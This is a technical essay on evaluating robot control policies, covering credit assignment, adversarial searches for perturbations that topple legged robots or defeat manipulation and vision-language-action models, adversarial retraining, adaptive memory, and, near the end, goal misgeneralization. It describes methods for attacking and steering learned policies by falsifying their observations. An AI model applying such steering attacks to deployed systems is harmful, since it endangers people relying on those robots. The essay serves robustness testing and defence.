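One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". This is a strong objection to using bits to measure how much optimization exists in the world, because different baselines give different answers and the formula doesn't specify which to use. The objection matters less to a tester, who can choose a baseline to fit the question. A tester can compare the trained policy with taking no action to see what the environment's mechanics do on their own, or with a hand-written rule to see whether training was worthwhile. In a platform game, hiding the coin from the agent shows how often it reaches the coin by accident.

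### Can the credit be divided?

In a comment on Flint's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested a test for a single component. Shah defines a task as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that target set. How well it solves the task depends on how fast the system reaches the target set and how robust the system is to perturbations. The robot solves the task of getting the ball to the bottom in the valley with barriers, but not in the smooth valley, where the ball gets there anyway.

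Flint's essay is more sceptical about singling out one component as the optimizer. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver optimizes their bank balance, since without a liver they couldn't earn anything. Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the liver is a necessary part of it. But he said there is often no answer to which part does the optimizing, and that asking is as mistaken as asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

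Shah's test gives an awkward result for the liver. Adding a liver to somebody who lacks one restores their tendency to make money, so the liver counts as solving the task. This accurately describes the effect of adding a liver, and is absurd only if we conclude that the liver alone is responsible.

Raffin and colleagues tested both methods, SAC and oscillators, on a cat-sized, four-legged robot with a spring between each motor and its link. In simulation, which included the springs, SAC reached 0.81 m/s and the oscillators 0.55 m/s. The ranking reversed on the real robot, where SAC reached only 0.04 m/s because its commands were too jerky, while the oscillators reached 0.36 m/s. How much a policy contributes therefore depends on the environment it runs in.

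A hypothetical robot with ankle springs that help it balance shows when it makes sense to divide credit between the policy and the environment. A tester runs it with and without the springs, and with and without the policy, and records how often it stays upright. The table gives three invented sets of results.

| | Neither | Springs only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
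| Cooperating | 0% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Redundant | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the independent case, the policy adds 50 percentage points with or without the springs, and the springs add 20 with or without the policy. These add up to the whole gain of 70 points, so the division is well defined.

In the cooperating case, the policy adds 10 points to the robot without springs and 70 to the robot with them. The springs add 20 points without the policy and 80 with it. Under Shah's test, the policy would get credit for turning a robot that usually falls into one that usually stands, and so would the springs. Averaging over the two orders in which the parts might be added (the Shapley value) gives the policy 40 points and the springs 50, but other rules would divide the credit differently. Flint is therefore right in this case that the robot's behaviour doesn't settle the matter.

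The redundant case is misleading in another way, because removing either part changes nothing. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well, unaware that the master Shin Jinseo is ready to take over if Filan starts playing badly. Removing Filan would raise the chance of winning, yet Filan is clearly choosing moves in order to win. Similarly, a policy may do all the balancing while a safety controller is on standby. A tester who only switched off the policy would conclude that it did nothing. Switching off the safety controller as well would correct the mistake.

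Whether two parts count as independent can also depend on whether their effects are measured as ratios or differences. Suppose the robot falls in 40% of runs with neither part, 20% with springs, 10% with the policy and 5% with both. The policy cuts falls to a quarter with or without the springs, so the parts are independent by ratio. They appear to interact when measured by difference, because the policy prevents 30 falls per 100 runs without the springs but only 15 with them.

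A policy trained with springs has learned to rely on them, so it may fail when they are removed, even if another policy could easily have learned to balance on rigid ankles. Testing the original policy without springs measures how much that policy depends on them. To find out whether the task requires springs, the tester has to train a new policy without them.

Most testers don't need to divide the credit between the policy and the environment, because they want to know what a given policy adds to a given robot. That question has a definite answer once they specify the baseline and the measure of success. In the cooperating case, the policy adds 70 points over no action on the robot as built, and this figure holds even though most of the same points could also be credited to the springs.

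## Searching for perturbations that make a policy fail

A policy can beat every baseline in random trials and still fail under a small, well-timed disturbance. Suppose a walking robot receives six pushes, one per second, each from one of ten directions, and exactly one of the million possible sequences knocks it over. A tester who tries 10,000 random sequences has a 99% chance of seeing no falls (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). The tester can then conclude that falls are rare under random pushes, but not that they are hard to cause deliberately.

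A guided search uses the robot's behavior before it falls to choose which pushes to try. Suppose each of the six pushes in the fatal sequence makes the robot sway more than the other nine directions would at that point. The tester can try all ten directions for the first push, keep the one that causes the most sway, and repeat this for each later push, which takes 60 runs in total. If the robot swayed no more than usual until it fell, sway couldn't guide the search, and trying the sequences one by one would take about half a million runs on average.

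### The search as an optimization problem

With perturbations, the closed loop becomes

s' = f(s, π(s + e), w),

where e is an error in what the policy receives, such as a false tilt reading or an unexpected velocity command, and w is a physical disturbance, such as a push or a step in the floor. Write δₜ for both together at step t. The tester then looks for the sequence δ₀, …, δ_T that

- maximizes the probability of failure,
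- while keeping |δₜ| ≤ ε at every step.

The limit ε is the budget. A budget can also restrict how fast δ changes or how many steps it affects.

Gradient-based methods calculate how a small change in each input would alter the policy's action, then change the inputs in the most harmful direction. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 attack of this kind. These methods are fast, but they need the network's weights. To plan several steps ahead, they also need the derivatives of f, which are unreliable when a foot or finger makes contact.

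Evolutionary methods try a batch of perturbations, keep the most harmful, vary them and repeat. They need only a score for each run. They are better suited to perturbations that a few numbers can describe, such as the shape of an object, than to those that need many, such as a separate push at each of 500 steps.

Reinforcement learning can train a second policy, the adversary, which observes the robot before choosing each perturbation, so it can wait until the robot is off balance. Once trained, it works from many starting states. But it needs its own training run, which may fail or find only one kind of attack. The categories also overlap, since some learned adversaries need access to the policy's internals. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists PA-AD as one that does and SA-RL as one that doesn't.

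### Attacks on a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries against two policies for ANYmal, a dog-sized robot. The first, a simple policy, walked without seeing the ground. On flat ground in simulation, it survived all 1,000 trials of each of four random push tests. An adversary limited to the same force, 100 newtons along each axis, made it fall every time.

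The comparison slightly favours the adversary, which could change its force at every control step, while the random forces were constant, brief or changed only once every two seconds. But faster changes can't fully explain the adversary's advantage. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues limited an adversary to five changes per second and invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the same policy by joystick. Only three volunteers made the robot fall within their five minutes. In their successful attacks, the robot stayed up for between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds against the adversary.

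The second policy had helped a team win an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The adversary could vary three things:

- velocity commands, by up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 radians per second;
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3 degrees;
- forces on the feet, by up to 15 newtons.

Each perturbation could change by at most a tenth of its limit per 0.02-second step. No single kind of perturbation made the robot fall, but every combination of two did, so testing them one at a time would have missed the weakness. On simulated stairs, the adversary turned the robot towards an edge and then made it fall there.

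Shi and colleagues could not reproduce the foot forces on hardware, so they tested false orientation readings combined with changing commands. The real robot lost its balance on flat ground, as the simulated one had, and an emergency stop activated before the robot hit the floor. When they reduced the orientation error to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

The adversary lost reward for every step the robot stayed up and gained some for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its motors. When Shi and colleagues instead gave the adversary the reverse of the walking policy's reward, it made the robot walk badly but not fall. The robot's penalties for bad walking counted as reward for the adversary, and a fall would have ended them. Shi and colleagues also attacked a conventional controller that plans movements with a model of the robot, and the robot fell then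 too, so such weaknesses aren't limited to neural networks.

### Humanoids and robot arms

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid and penalized the adversary for every step on which it intervened. In one simulated run, the adversary did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground, then made it fall with a few perturbations as it reached the stairs. A policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4% of trials under random perturbations, but in none under adversarial perturbations with the same limits.

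In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to find small changes in an object's shape that make a robot arm's policy fail. When a real arm had to insert a plug into a socket, its success rate fell from 90% with the original plug to 22.5% and 55% with two altered, 3D-printed versions. On a grasping task, the search reduced success by 76% on average, while random deformations reduced it by 65%. Guided search therefore helps much less when failures are common.

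*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched for scenes that are difficult for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The models tested learned mainly from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The search varied 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours. It kept the hardest scene for each region of a map of the model's internal responses, so it found many different failures instead of variations on one. One model, π₀.₅, succeeded in 98.4% of trials on the ordinary tasks but only 38.0% on scenes from this search.

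Zhao and colleagues discarded scenes in which the model failed all four attempts, because those scenes might be impossible. For the same reason, sampling at random from a wider range can't replace a search. When they drew scenes uniformly from the whole permitted range, a weaker model, π₀-FAST, never both succeeded and failed on the same scene in 3,200 runs.

Other recent work still uses a fixed set of disturbances. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) tests a four-legged robot on a grid of disturbances and reports 77% average survival with a partly learned controller, compared with 50% for the conventional controller it builds on. Such a grid allows a fair comparison of the two controllers but can miss the worst case.

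### Where the system goes when it fails

Most of these attacks are designed to make the robot collapse, which takes the system out of its basin of attraction unless the policy can get the robot back up.

The system may also settle into another stable pattern, which is easy to overlook if the machine keeps moving. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied policies that swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. Even policies with high average returns had starting states from which the system kept moving for a long time without balancing. Cyranka and colleagues proved that some of these motions repeat forever, using arithmetic that keeps track of every rounding error. Simple formulas fitted to the networks had more of these motions than the networks did, but the proofs include a repeating motion under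 a deep network. Since the motions are stable, a single push could trap the system in one, as in the faulty corridor.

An attacker may also steer the system to a state of its choice. The "enchanting attack" in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) was designed to lure a game-playing policy to a target state by altering the images it received. To choose a reachable target, the experimenters saved the game, took random actions, recorded the resulting state and restored the saved position. The attack was less effective in games with several randomly moving enemies, because it relied on predicting future images. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) altered the physics instead, for example to turn over a simulated one-legged robot. A learned search came closer to the chosen state than a random search.

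Bai and colleagues steer a policy towards a kind of behaviour rather than a single state. They use people's preferences between pairs of short runs to train an "intention policy" that behaves as the attacker wants. The adversary then adds small errors to the victim's observations so that the victim's actions match those of the intention policy.

An adversary that steers a policy by adding errors to its input changes the closed loop without changing the policy. If the adversary picks its error e(s) from the current state, the system follows s' = f(s, π(s + e(s))), which can have a different target set. Switching the adversary off and continuing the run shows whether the new outcome depends on it. If the system returns to its old target set, the adversary was keeping it away. If the system stays at the new outcome, the policy has a second target set of its own.

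### Are the perturbations realistic?

Limiting disturbances to sizes measured on real robots partly answers the common objection that a robot will never meet such carefully chosen disturbances. Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture recordings and found errors of almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground, about the size of the disturbances that made it fall. Their first adversaries jumped between extreme values, which real sensor errors seldom do, so the researchers added a penalty that made the attacks smoother.

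This deals with the size of each error but not its timing. The adversary observes the robot and coordinates false readings with awkward commands, whereas real errors and commands aren't coordinated. Suppose a 3-degree error occurs on 1% of steps and the robot falls after ten such errors in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of any given ten steps have one is 10⁻²⁰. If each error lasts at least ten steps, a single error is enough to make the robot fall. Two sensors with the same error range can therefore carry very different risks.

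In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) used reinforcement learning to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure, and tested the method on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Adaptive stress testing requires a believable model of how often each disturbance occurs, but it lets testers fix the most likely failures first.

How often a disturbance occurs naturally matters much less if someone is attacking the robot on purpose. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) suggests that an attacker could read a robot's stride from video and strike when its footing is least stable. The tester should decide whether the test covers accidents or sabotage before setting limits on the perturbations.

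### What retraining changes

Adversarial training, which adds the attacks to the policy's training, can fix one weakness but leave another. Shi and colleagues showed this with a policy trained only on pushes from roughly in front or behind. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the policy handled leftward pushes better, but a second adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the right. Another round of training improved how it handled pushes in both directions. The policy had been vulnerable to sideways pushes from the start, so the first round probably didn't create the second weakness.

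For the contest-winning policy, Shi and colleagues replaced random perturbations with the adversary's in 5% of cases. New adversaries using orientation errors of up to 5 degrees then failed to topple the robot, both in simulation and on hardware. The average error in following velocity commands rose by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains. This is strong evidence of a wider safe region, but it doesn't guarantee one, because each training run for an adversary tends to find only one kind of attack.

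The best evidence of a wider basin comes from tests that the adversary didn't design. Zhang and colleagues trained a G1 policy against their adversary and tested it on the real robot, with 20 trials per terrain. Compared with domain randomization alone, success rose from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes. The policy also succeeded in 95.7% of trials under attack, but the paper doesn't specify whether they trained a fresh adversary for that test.

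Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, trained a small two-legged robot in five rounds of attack and repair. The adversary pushed the robot's feet and falsified its commands and the measured direction of gravity. In ten-second simulated tests with steady forces on the torso, the average time before a fall rose from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds. With the largest random changes to its commands, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 runs, up from 12. The repaired policy used 5–12% more motor torque in the five movements that both policies completed without falling. If the comparison policy didn't receive the 1,000 extra training steps of the five rounds, longer training may explain some of the improvement.

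For robot arms, it is less clear how broadly retraining helps. Goel and colleagues retrained a separate policy on each of two altered plugs, and success on the real arm rose from 22.5% to 90% with one and from 55% to 82.5% with the other. They report no loss with the original plug, but in simulation the first policy's success with it fell from 96% to 87.5%. They tested each policy only on the original plug and the altered one it had practised with, so these results don't show whether it can handle other shapes.

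Zhao and colleagues trained each model to imitate its own successes in difficult scenes and tested it on a fifth of the scenes, which they had held out of training. The table gives success rates before and after this training.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Unseen difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 96.8% → 89.6% | 54.8% → 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% → 93.8% | 47.2% → 69.1% |
| π₀.₅ | 98.4% → 95.6% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

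The trade-off was worthwhile for two of the models but not for π₀-FAST, which lost seven points on ordinary tasks and gained about one. Training it instead on scenes from a search that ignored diversity reduced its success on the difficult scenes in the table from 54.8% to 36.9%. It did slightly worse even on unseen scenes from that same search. Retraining on a narrow set of failures can therefore weaken a policy elsewhere.

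Separate defences can have the same problem. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), programs that attacked and defended a humanoid robot took turns adapting to each other. After the defender began checking for implausible readings, later attacks kept their false readings below its thresholds. The robot reached its goal in only 11 of the 90 trials that paired a defence with an attack known to disrupt the mission. In the other 30 defended trials, the robot failed 16 times even though the attack had not stopped it when it was undefended, so some of the defences may have caused failures themselves.

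Older studies found adversarial training hard to justify. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) examined driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition, and concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Results for walking robots are much better, but they still depend on how much the policy is attacked during training. Zhang and colleagues found that a policy trained under constant attack did worse in undisturbed conditions than one trained with domain randomization. Attacking only at vulnerable moments reduced this loss, but when they penalized each attack too heavily, the adversary rarely attacked and the policy learned less from it.

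## Policies with memory and recovery under unfamiliar dynamics

Adversarial training changes a policy's weights before deployment. A policy with memory can also adjust while it runs, with its weights fixed, because its recent experience affects its next action.

Suppose somebody may have swapped the left and right controls in the ten-cell corridor, and the policy can see only its cell number. With normal controls, a policy with one fixed action per cell has to choose "right" in cells 1 to 9 to get from cell 1 to cell 10. With swapped controls, the same choices take it to cell 1, so no such policy works in both cases. A policy can handle both if it remembers just its previous cell and the control it last used, tries the other control whenever a move fails to take it right, and stays put in cell 10. From cell 5 with swapped controls, it steps to cell 4, switches, and reaches cell 10 on step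 7, compared with step 5 under normal controls.

Changes in mass, friction or motor strength cause the same difficulty. A torque command that lifts a leg with a healthy motor is too small with a worn one, but the joint angles may look the same when the policy has to act. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) reports that policies trained on healthy motors survived 57–70% of runs with degraded motors, depending on the type of network. Policies trained on degraded motors survived every run with healthy motors.

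With memory h, the configuration is the pair (s, h), and each step updates both parts:

s' = f(s, π(s, h)), h' = g(s, h).

A push changes the robot's state s, and erasing the policy's memory changes h. A worn motor changes the dynamics f but leaves h as it was, so the memory may still reflect how the robot behaved before the wear.

### Estimating the hidden factors

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), trained a controller for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. In the first stage, the simulator gave the policy 17 numbers that a real robot lacks, describing the robot's mass and center of mass, the strength of each motor, and the friction and height of the ground. An encoder network compressed these into eight numbers, called z, and reinforcement learning trained the encoder and the policy together.

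In the second stage, Kumar and colleagues trained another network, the adaptation module, to estimate z from the last half second of movements and commands. This is possible because a heavy load or a slippery floor makes the legs move differently from what the policy commanded. They collected the training data while the robot walked using the module's own estimates, which were poor at first. Otherwise the module would have trained only on smooth walking and might have failed as soon as the robot stumbled.

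Both networks then ran on the real robot with fixed weights. In simulated tests, where the physics changed at random about once a second, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 76.2% when it was given the true z. A policy trained without z succeeded in 62.4%, so the memory added only 11 percentage points over a good fixed reaction. Removing the adaptation module lowered success by 21 points, to 52.1%. The extra 10 points were lost because the policy had learned to rely on the input that was removed.

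Kumar and colleagues also recorded the estimate while the real A1 crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic over its feet. Parts of the estimate shifted when the robot began to slip. Its gait soon returned to roughly the old rhythm, with larger torques, but the estimate stayed at its new value because the floor was still slippery. Testers should therefore judge recovery by the robot's behavior, without requiring its memory to return to its earlier state. They should also check that the robot is doing its task, since an A1 with more than 8 kg on its back and no adaptation module rarely fell but didn't move forward.

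### Leaving the memory to training

Unlike RMA, which specifies what the memory should estimate, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) leaves this to reinforcement learning. Its policy is a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it at every step. The network's inputs include the last action, the reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Each training trial consists of several episodes in one randomly chosen world. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new world begins.

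Training maximizes the reward over the whole trial. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this rewards exploring a new world quickly, since what the policy finds in the first episode can help in later ones. Training changes the weights slowly, over many worlds, while the hidden state adapts within a single world. The name RL² refers to this nesting of one learning process inside another.

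Duan and colleagues trained such a policy to find a target in small mazes, with two episodes per maze. In new mazes, its successful runs took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. The third, fourth and fifth episodes took about 43 steps each. In mazes larger than those used in training, the second route was at least as short as the first in 71% of cases, compared with 92% in small mazes. The policy occasionally searched from scratch for a target it had already found.

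### The Rubik's cube hand

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) applied the same idea to a robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They trained a recurrent policy entirely in simulation, with randomized physics. On the real hand, the best version completed a sequence of 26 face turns, the most needed to solve any cube, in two of ten trials.

Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips to test whether the policy was learning about its surroundings during a trial. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. They then repeated the experiment with an interruption after the 10th and 30th flips.

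Erasing the memory slowed the next flip, but the policy then sped up again. It rarely dropped the cube, probably because the cube was already well placed in the hand. Randomly changing the physics while keeping the memory also slowed the policy, but caused more failures than erasing the memory did. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was still choosing actions that suited the old physics. This is plausible, but a sudden change in the physics might cause failures whatever the memory contains. Changing the physics and erasing the memory in the same run would distinguish the two explanations.

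The third version disabled a random joint in the hand. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never did quite as well as one that had the broken joint from the start. It may have kept outdated information about the hand, or it may have had less time to learn about the broken joint.

The average times include only the trials that reached all 50 flips. Difficult trials tend to end early, so if the average for each flip had included every trial still running, the share of easy trials would have grown from flip to flip. Even a policy without memory would then have seemed to improve.

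Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the cube's properties from the policy's hidden state. At the start of a run, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance. After a few seconds they were right more than 80% of the time, although nobody had trained the policy to record the cube's size. For the cube's mass, which probably matters less, accuracy was only 50–60%.

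### Damaged and unseen bodies

More recent policies use much longer memories to control bodies that were absent from their training. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. The policy is a transformer, a network that can use a stored history directly instead of compressing it into a single hidden state. The history covers up to about 18 seconds and isn't cleared when the robot falls. The policy receives no description of the robot's body.

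Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, and scored each robot from 0 to 1 on how far it travelled towards a goal. LocoFormer averaged 0.96, or 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained separately for each robot averaged 0.99. A policy that received a description of the body but could look back only 64 steps (just over a second) scored 0.78. A recurrent network trained in the same way as LocoFormer scored 0.37, so a policy with memory doesn't necessarily learn to use it well.

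When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds. After they cut off the lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began moving forward with large swings of its thighs. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked on its third, with the earlier falls still in memory. These trials were demonstrations without success rates. The simulated tests give better evidence that experience helps, because robots with doubled variation in their physics stayed up longer when they had more time to adapt.

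*PolyMorph* (Jeon et al., 2026) also uses one policy to control robots with different numbers of legs, but it gives the policy a file that describes the body, and that file doesn't change when a leg breaks. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai et al., 2026) handles such changes by estimating part of the description from the last 0.4 seconds of movement. Li, Ai and colleagues tested the method on a real Unitree Go2, a 15.7 kg four-legged robot, by restricting the joints of one leg or loading the robot with battery packs. For comparison, they ran the same policy with a fixed description of the undamaged, unloaded robot. The table gives successes in ten trials, converted from the paper's scaled scores.

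| Change to the robot | Frozen description | Estimated description |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 | 3 |
| One leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 | 8 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 | 7 |
| 5 kg load | 0 | 5 |

The estimate clearly helps, but the paper describes walking with the 5 kg load as stable even though half of those trials failed. The frozen description is also a weak baseline, for the same reason as RMA without its module. In simulation, a policy that turns recent history directly into actions generally did worse than Li and colleagues' method on altered bodies.

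In all these trials, the change was present from the start. Li and colleagues also restricted the leg and added the load while the robot was walking. The estimate adjusted within about 0.4 seconds and the gait changed accordingly, but they report these runs only as examples.

Other groups are working on failing motors. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) estimates how much strength each joint has left, which suits motors that weaken gradually. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) tests sudden failures on the much heavier 68 kg Kyon robot by cutting all power to a joint while the robot walks.

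### Memories that settle into cycles

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* examines what the hidden state does once a policy has adapted. The policies were several kinds of recurrent network, trained in the style of RL² on random mazes and on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. In the mazes, the policy saw only the nine cells around it, so it had to remember the way.

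The study treats policy and environment as a hybrid dynamical system, which usually follows a regular rule but jumps at certain events. With x = (s, h),

- x' = flow(x), while the episode continues;
- x' = jump(x), when the episode ends.

The jump puts s back at the start of the maze and leaves the hidden state h unchanged. Once the policy has found the goal, it repeats its route in every episode, and h follows a closed loop. The route, the jump and the loop in memory form a limit cycle of the whole configuration.

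To test whether nearby runs converge on the cycle, the researchers started a second run with a tiny error and measured the gap δₖ between the two runs after k steps. The finite-time Lyapunov indicator over K steps is

λ = [log(δ₁/δ₀) + log(δ₂/δ₁) + … + log(δ_K/δ_{K−1})] / (K − 1).

If the gap halves at every step, from 0.08 to 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, each of the four logarithms is −0.69 and λ is −2.77/3 = −0.92. If the gap doubled at every step, λ would be +0.92. A true average would divide by K, here 4, but the difference is negligible at the study's K = 1,000.

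The logarithms add up to log(δ_K/δ₀), so only the first and last gaps affect the result. A gap that went from 0.08 to 0.16, 0.32, 0.02 and 0.005 would also give −0.92, even though it first quadrupled. The indicator therefore can't rule out a temporary departure from the route. It also doesn't measure the size of the basin, because the initial error is tiny.

In one maze setting and two settings of the game Jumper, the indicator was mostly negative for trained networks and positive for random ones. Larger disturbances to the hidden state also usually died away. Recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or other fish keep moving and the images follow no regular sequence. These tests changed the hidden state but not the stream of observations. If the policy was receiving recorded observations, its disturbed memory couldn't affect the observations that followed,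 which made returning to the cycle easier than it would be in a live game.

Because the resets make the maze repeat, that repetition alone could drive any network into a loop. To test this, the researchers repeatedly played a recorded sequence of observations to a trained network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Many runs settled into loops, but most of these loops produced the wrong actions, which in a real maze would have taken the policy off the recorded route and broken the loop. Only loops that reproduced the recorded actions could sustain themselves, and the researchers found none of these in random networks.

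The paper also proves that the hidden state converges on a single loop if the observations repeat exactly and every update shrinks the gap between two hidden states by at least a fixed factor. If each update multiplies the gap by 0.9 and the loop has 20 steps, the gap falls to about 12% of its size on each lap (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). But the proof assumes that the observations repeat, and a policy that strayed from its usual path would receive different ones.

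### Do the cycles explain generalization?

The study argues that the cycles it reports make recurrent policies less sensitive to irrelevant variation, and that this helps them generalize better than policies without memory. There is good evidence for the cycles but much weaker evidence for this explanation. The measurements begin after the policy has solved a new maze and started to repeat its route, so the cycle could be a result of success rather than its cause. The study also compares the trained policies with random networks, which differ from them in almost every way, rather than with trained policies that generalize badly.

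A negative indicator also doesn't show where the policy goes, and a policy that had learned a useless route could be as stable as one that had learned a useful one. For example, two runs of the always-right corridor policy that start in neighbouring cells both end up in cell 10, wherever the reward is.

Conversely, policies can do well without this kind of stability. The chaotic policies in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* earned far more reward on simulated walking and running tasks than a controller that took no actions. This is evidence against a general rule that competent policies are the ones whose runs converge. It doesn't contradict the maze findings, because the walking and running tasks don't send the policy through the same maze repeatedly.

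The limit-cycle study's best causal evidence that a policy's hidden state contains its route, and that the policy uses it, comes from transplanting memories. A policy in a maze usually needed about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route. The researchers took a hidden state from a settled run, kept only the components most closely correlated with the route, and replaced the rest with random values. With this implanted memory, the policy typically settled in about 50 steps. When they instead randomized those components and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared. The experiment doesn't show whether a memory that runs in cycles helps in an unfamiliar maze. One could test this by training many policies, some without memory, and checking whether those with the most negative indicators do best in new mazes.

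### Changing the dynamics in mid-run

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of policies that adapt through stored experience, argue that average reward and success on new tasks can't establish that a policy copes with change. They recommend measuring recovery after a change and sensitivity to outdated memory. A test that does both could go as follows:

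1. Let the closed loop settle, then save the complete configuration (s, h).
2. Change one physical factor, such as the friction or the strength of a motor, and leave s alone.
3. Measure how long the policy takes to return to its target set and stay there. Count runs that never return separately.
4. Repeat this from the same saved configuration with the memory erased, with it frozen, and with a memory copied from a run that has already settled under the new dynamics.
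5. Repeat all of these runs without the physical change, to see how much harm the interference with memory does by itself.

To see what the test can reveal, suppose the policy in the corridor now keeps a running tally instead of relying on its last move. Each move that fits normal controls adds 1, each move that fits swapped controls subtracts 1, and a push against a wall changes nothing. The policy presses "right" if the tally is positive and "left" if it is negative, and chooses between them at random if it is zero. As before, it stays in cell 10. After several episodes with normal controls, the tally is 20 and the policy is in cell 5 when somebody swaps the controls. The table gives the number of steps to cell 10.

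| Memory | Controls unchanged | Controls swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and updated (tally 20) | 5 | Never arrives |
| Erased, then updated | 6 on average | 6 on average |
| Frozen at 20 | 5 | Never arrives |
| Copied from a run with swapped controls (tally −20) | Never arrives | 5 |

With its old memory, the policy presses "right" and moves left. Four such moves lower the tally to 16 and bring the agent to cell 1, where it pushes against the wall and gets no further evidence. The tally therefore stays at 16, and the policy keeps pressing the wrong control. The state "cell 1, tally 16" is a fixed point only because the memory is wrong. If the memory is erased, the policy tries both controls and soon finds the one that works. A tester who looked only at the agent's position might conclude that the policy can't handle swapped controls.

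Freezing the memory is harder to interpret in a real network. In RMA, a tester can freeze the estimate z and leave the rest of the controller running. But a recurrent policy's hidden state may also track how far the agent has got along its route, so freezing all of it could stop the policy from working even if nothing else has changed. The runs without a physical change would show whether this happens.

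How long a wrong estimate can last depends partly on how far back the policy's memory goes. RMA's module uses only the last half second and LocoFormer's history covers about 18 seconds, while a recurrent network has no such limit. Erasing the memory could also test whether outdated information was holding back the policy that controlled OpenAI's hand after a joint broke. Erasing it when the joint broke should have helped the policy catch up if so, but would have made no difference or set it back further if the policy only needed more time to learn about the joint.

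## Moving the goal: CoinRun, maze and key-collecting agents

A policy that recovers from every push, worn motor or lost memory may still be recovering to the wrong place. In the ten-cell corridor, this became visible only when the reward moved away from the right-hand end. The same test works on trained networks:

1. Find a feature that accompanied the intended goal throughout training, such as a place, a colour or a helpful partner.
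2. Build new environments that separate the two and change as little else as possible.
3. Run the finished policy there without further training, and record whether it follows the goal or the feature.
4. Check that it still has its skills, and work out how often a policy that ignored the goal would reach it by accident.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish capability failure, in which an agent misses the goal because it has lost its skills, from goal misgeneralization, in which it uses its skills to pursue a different goal. They were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also showed a capability failure by changing the contrast of the images that a game-playing agent received.

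Under their definition, the policy must earn little reward in the new environment but still act as if it had a goal. They judge this by whether a model of a goal-seeking agent predicts the policy's rollouts better than a model of an aimless one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the policy must be able to reach the intended goal in the new setting with at most a little extra training. An agent that runs past a coin because it can't jump onto the coin's platform would meet the first definition but not this stricter one.

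### CoinRun

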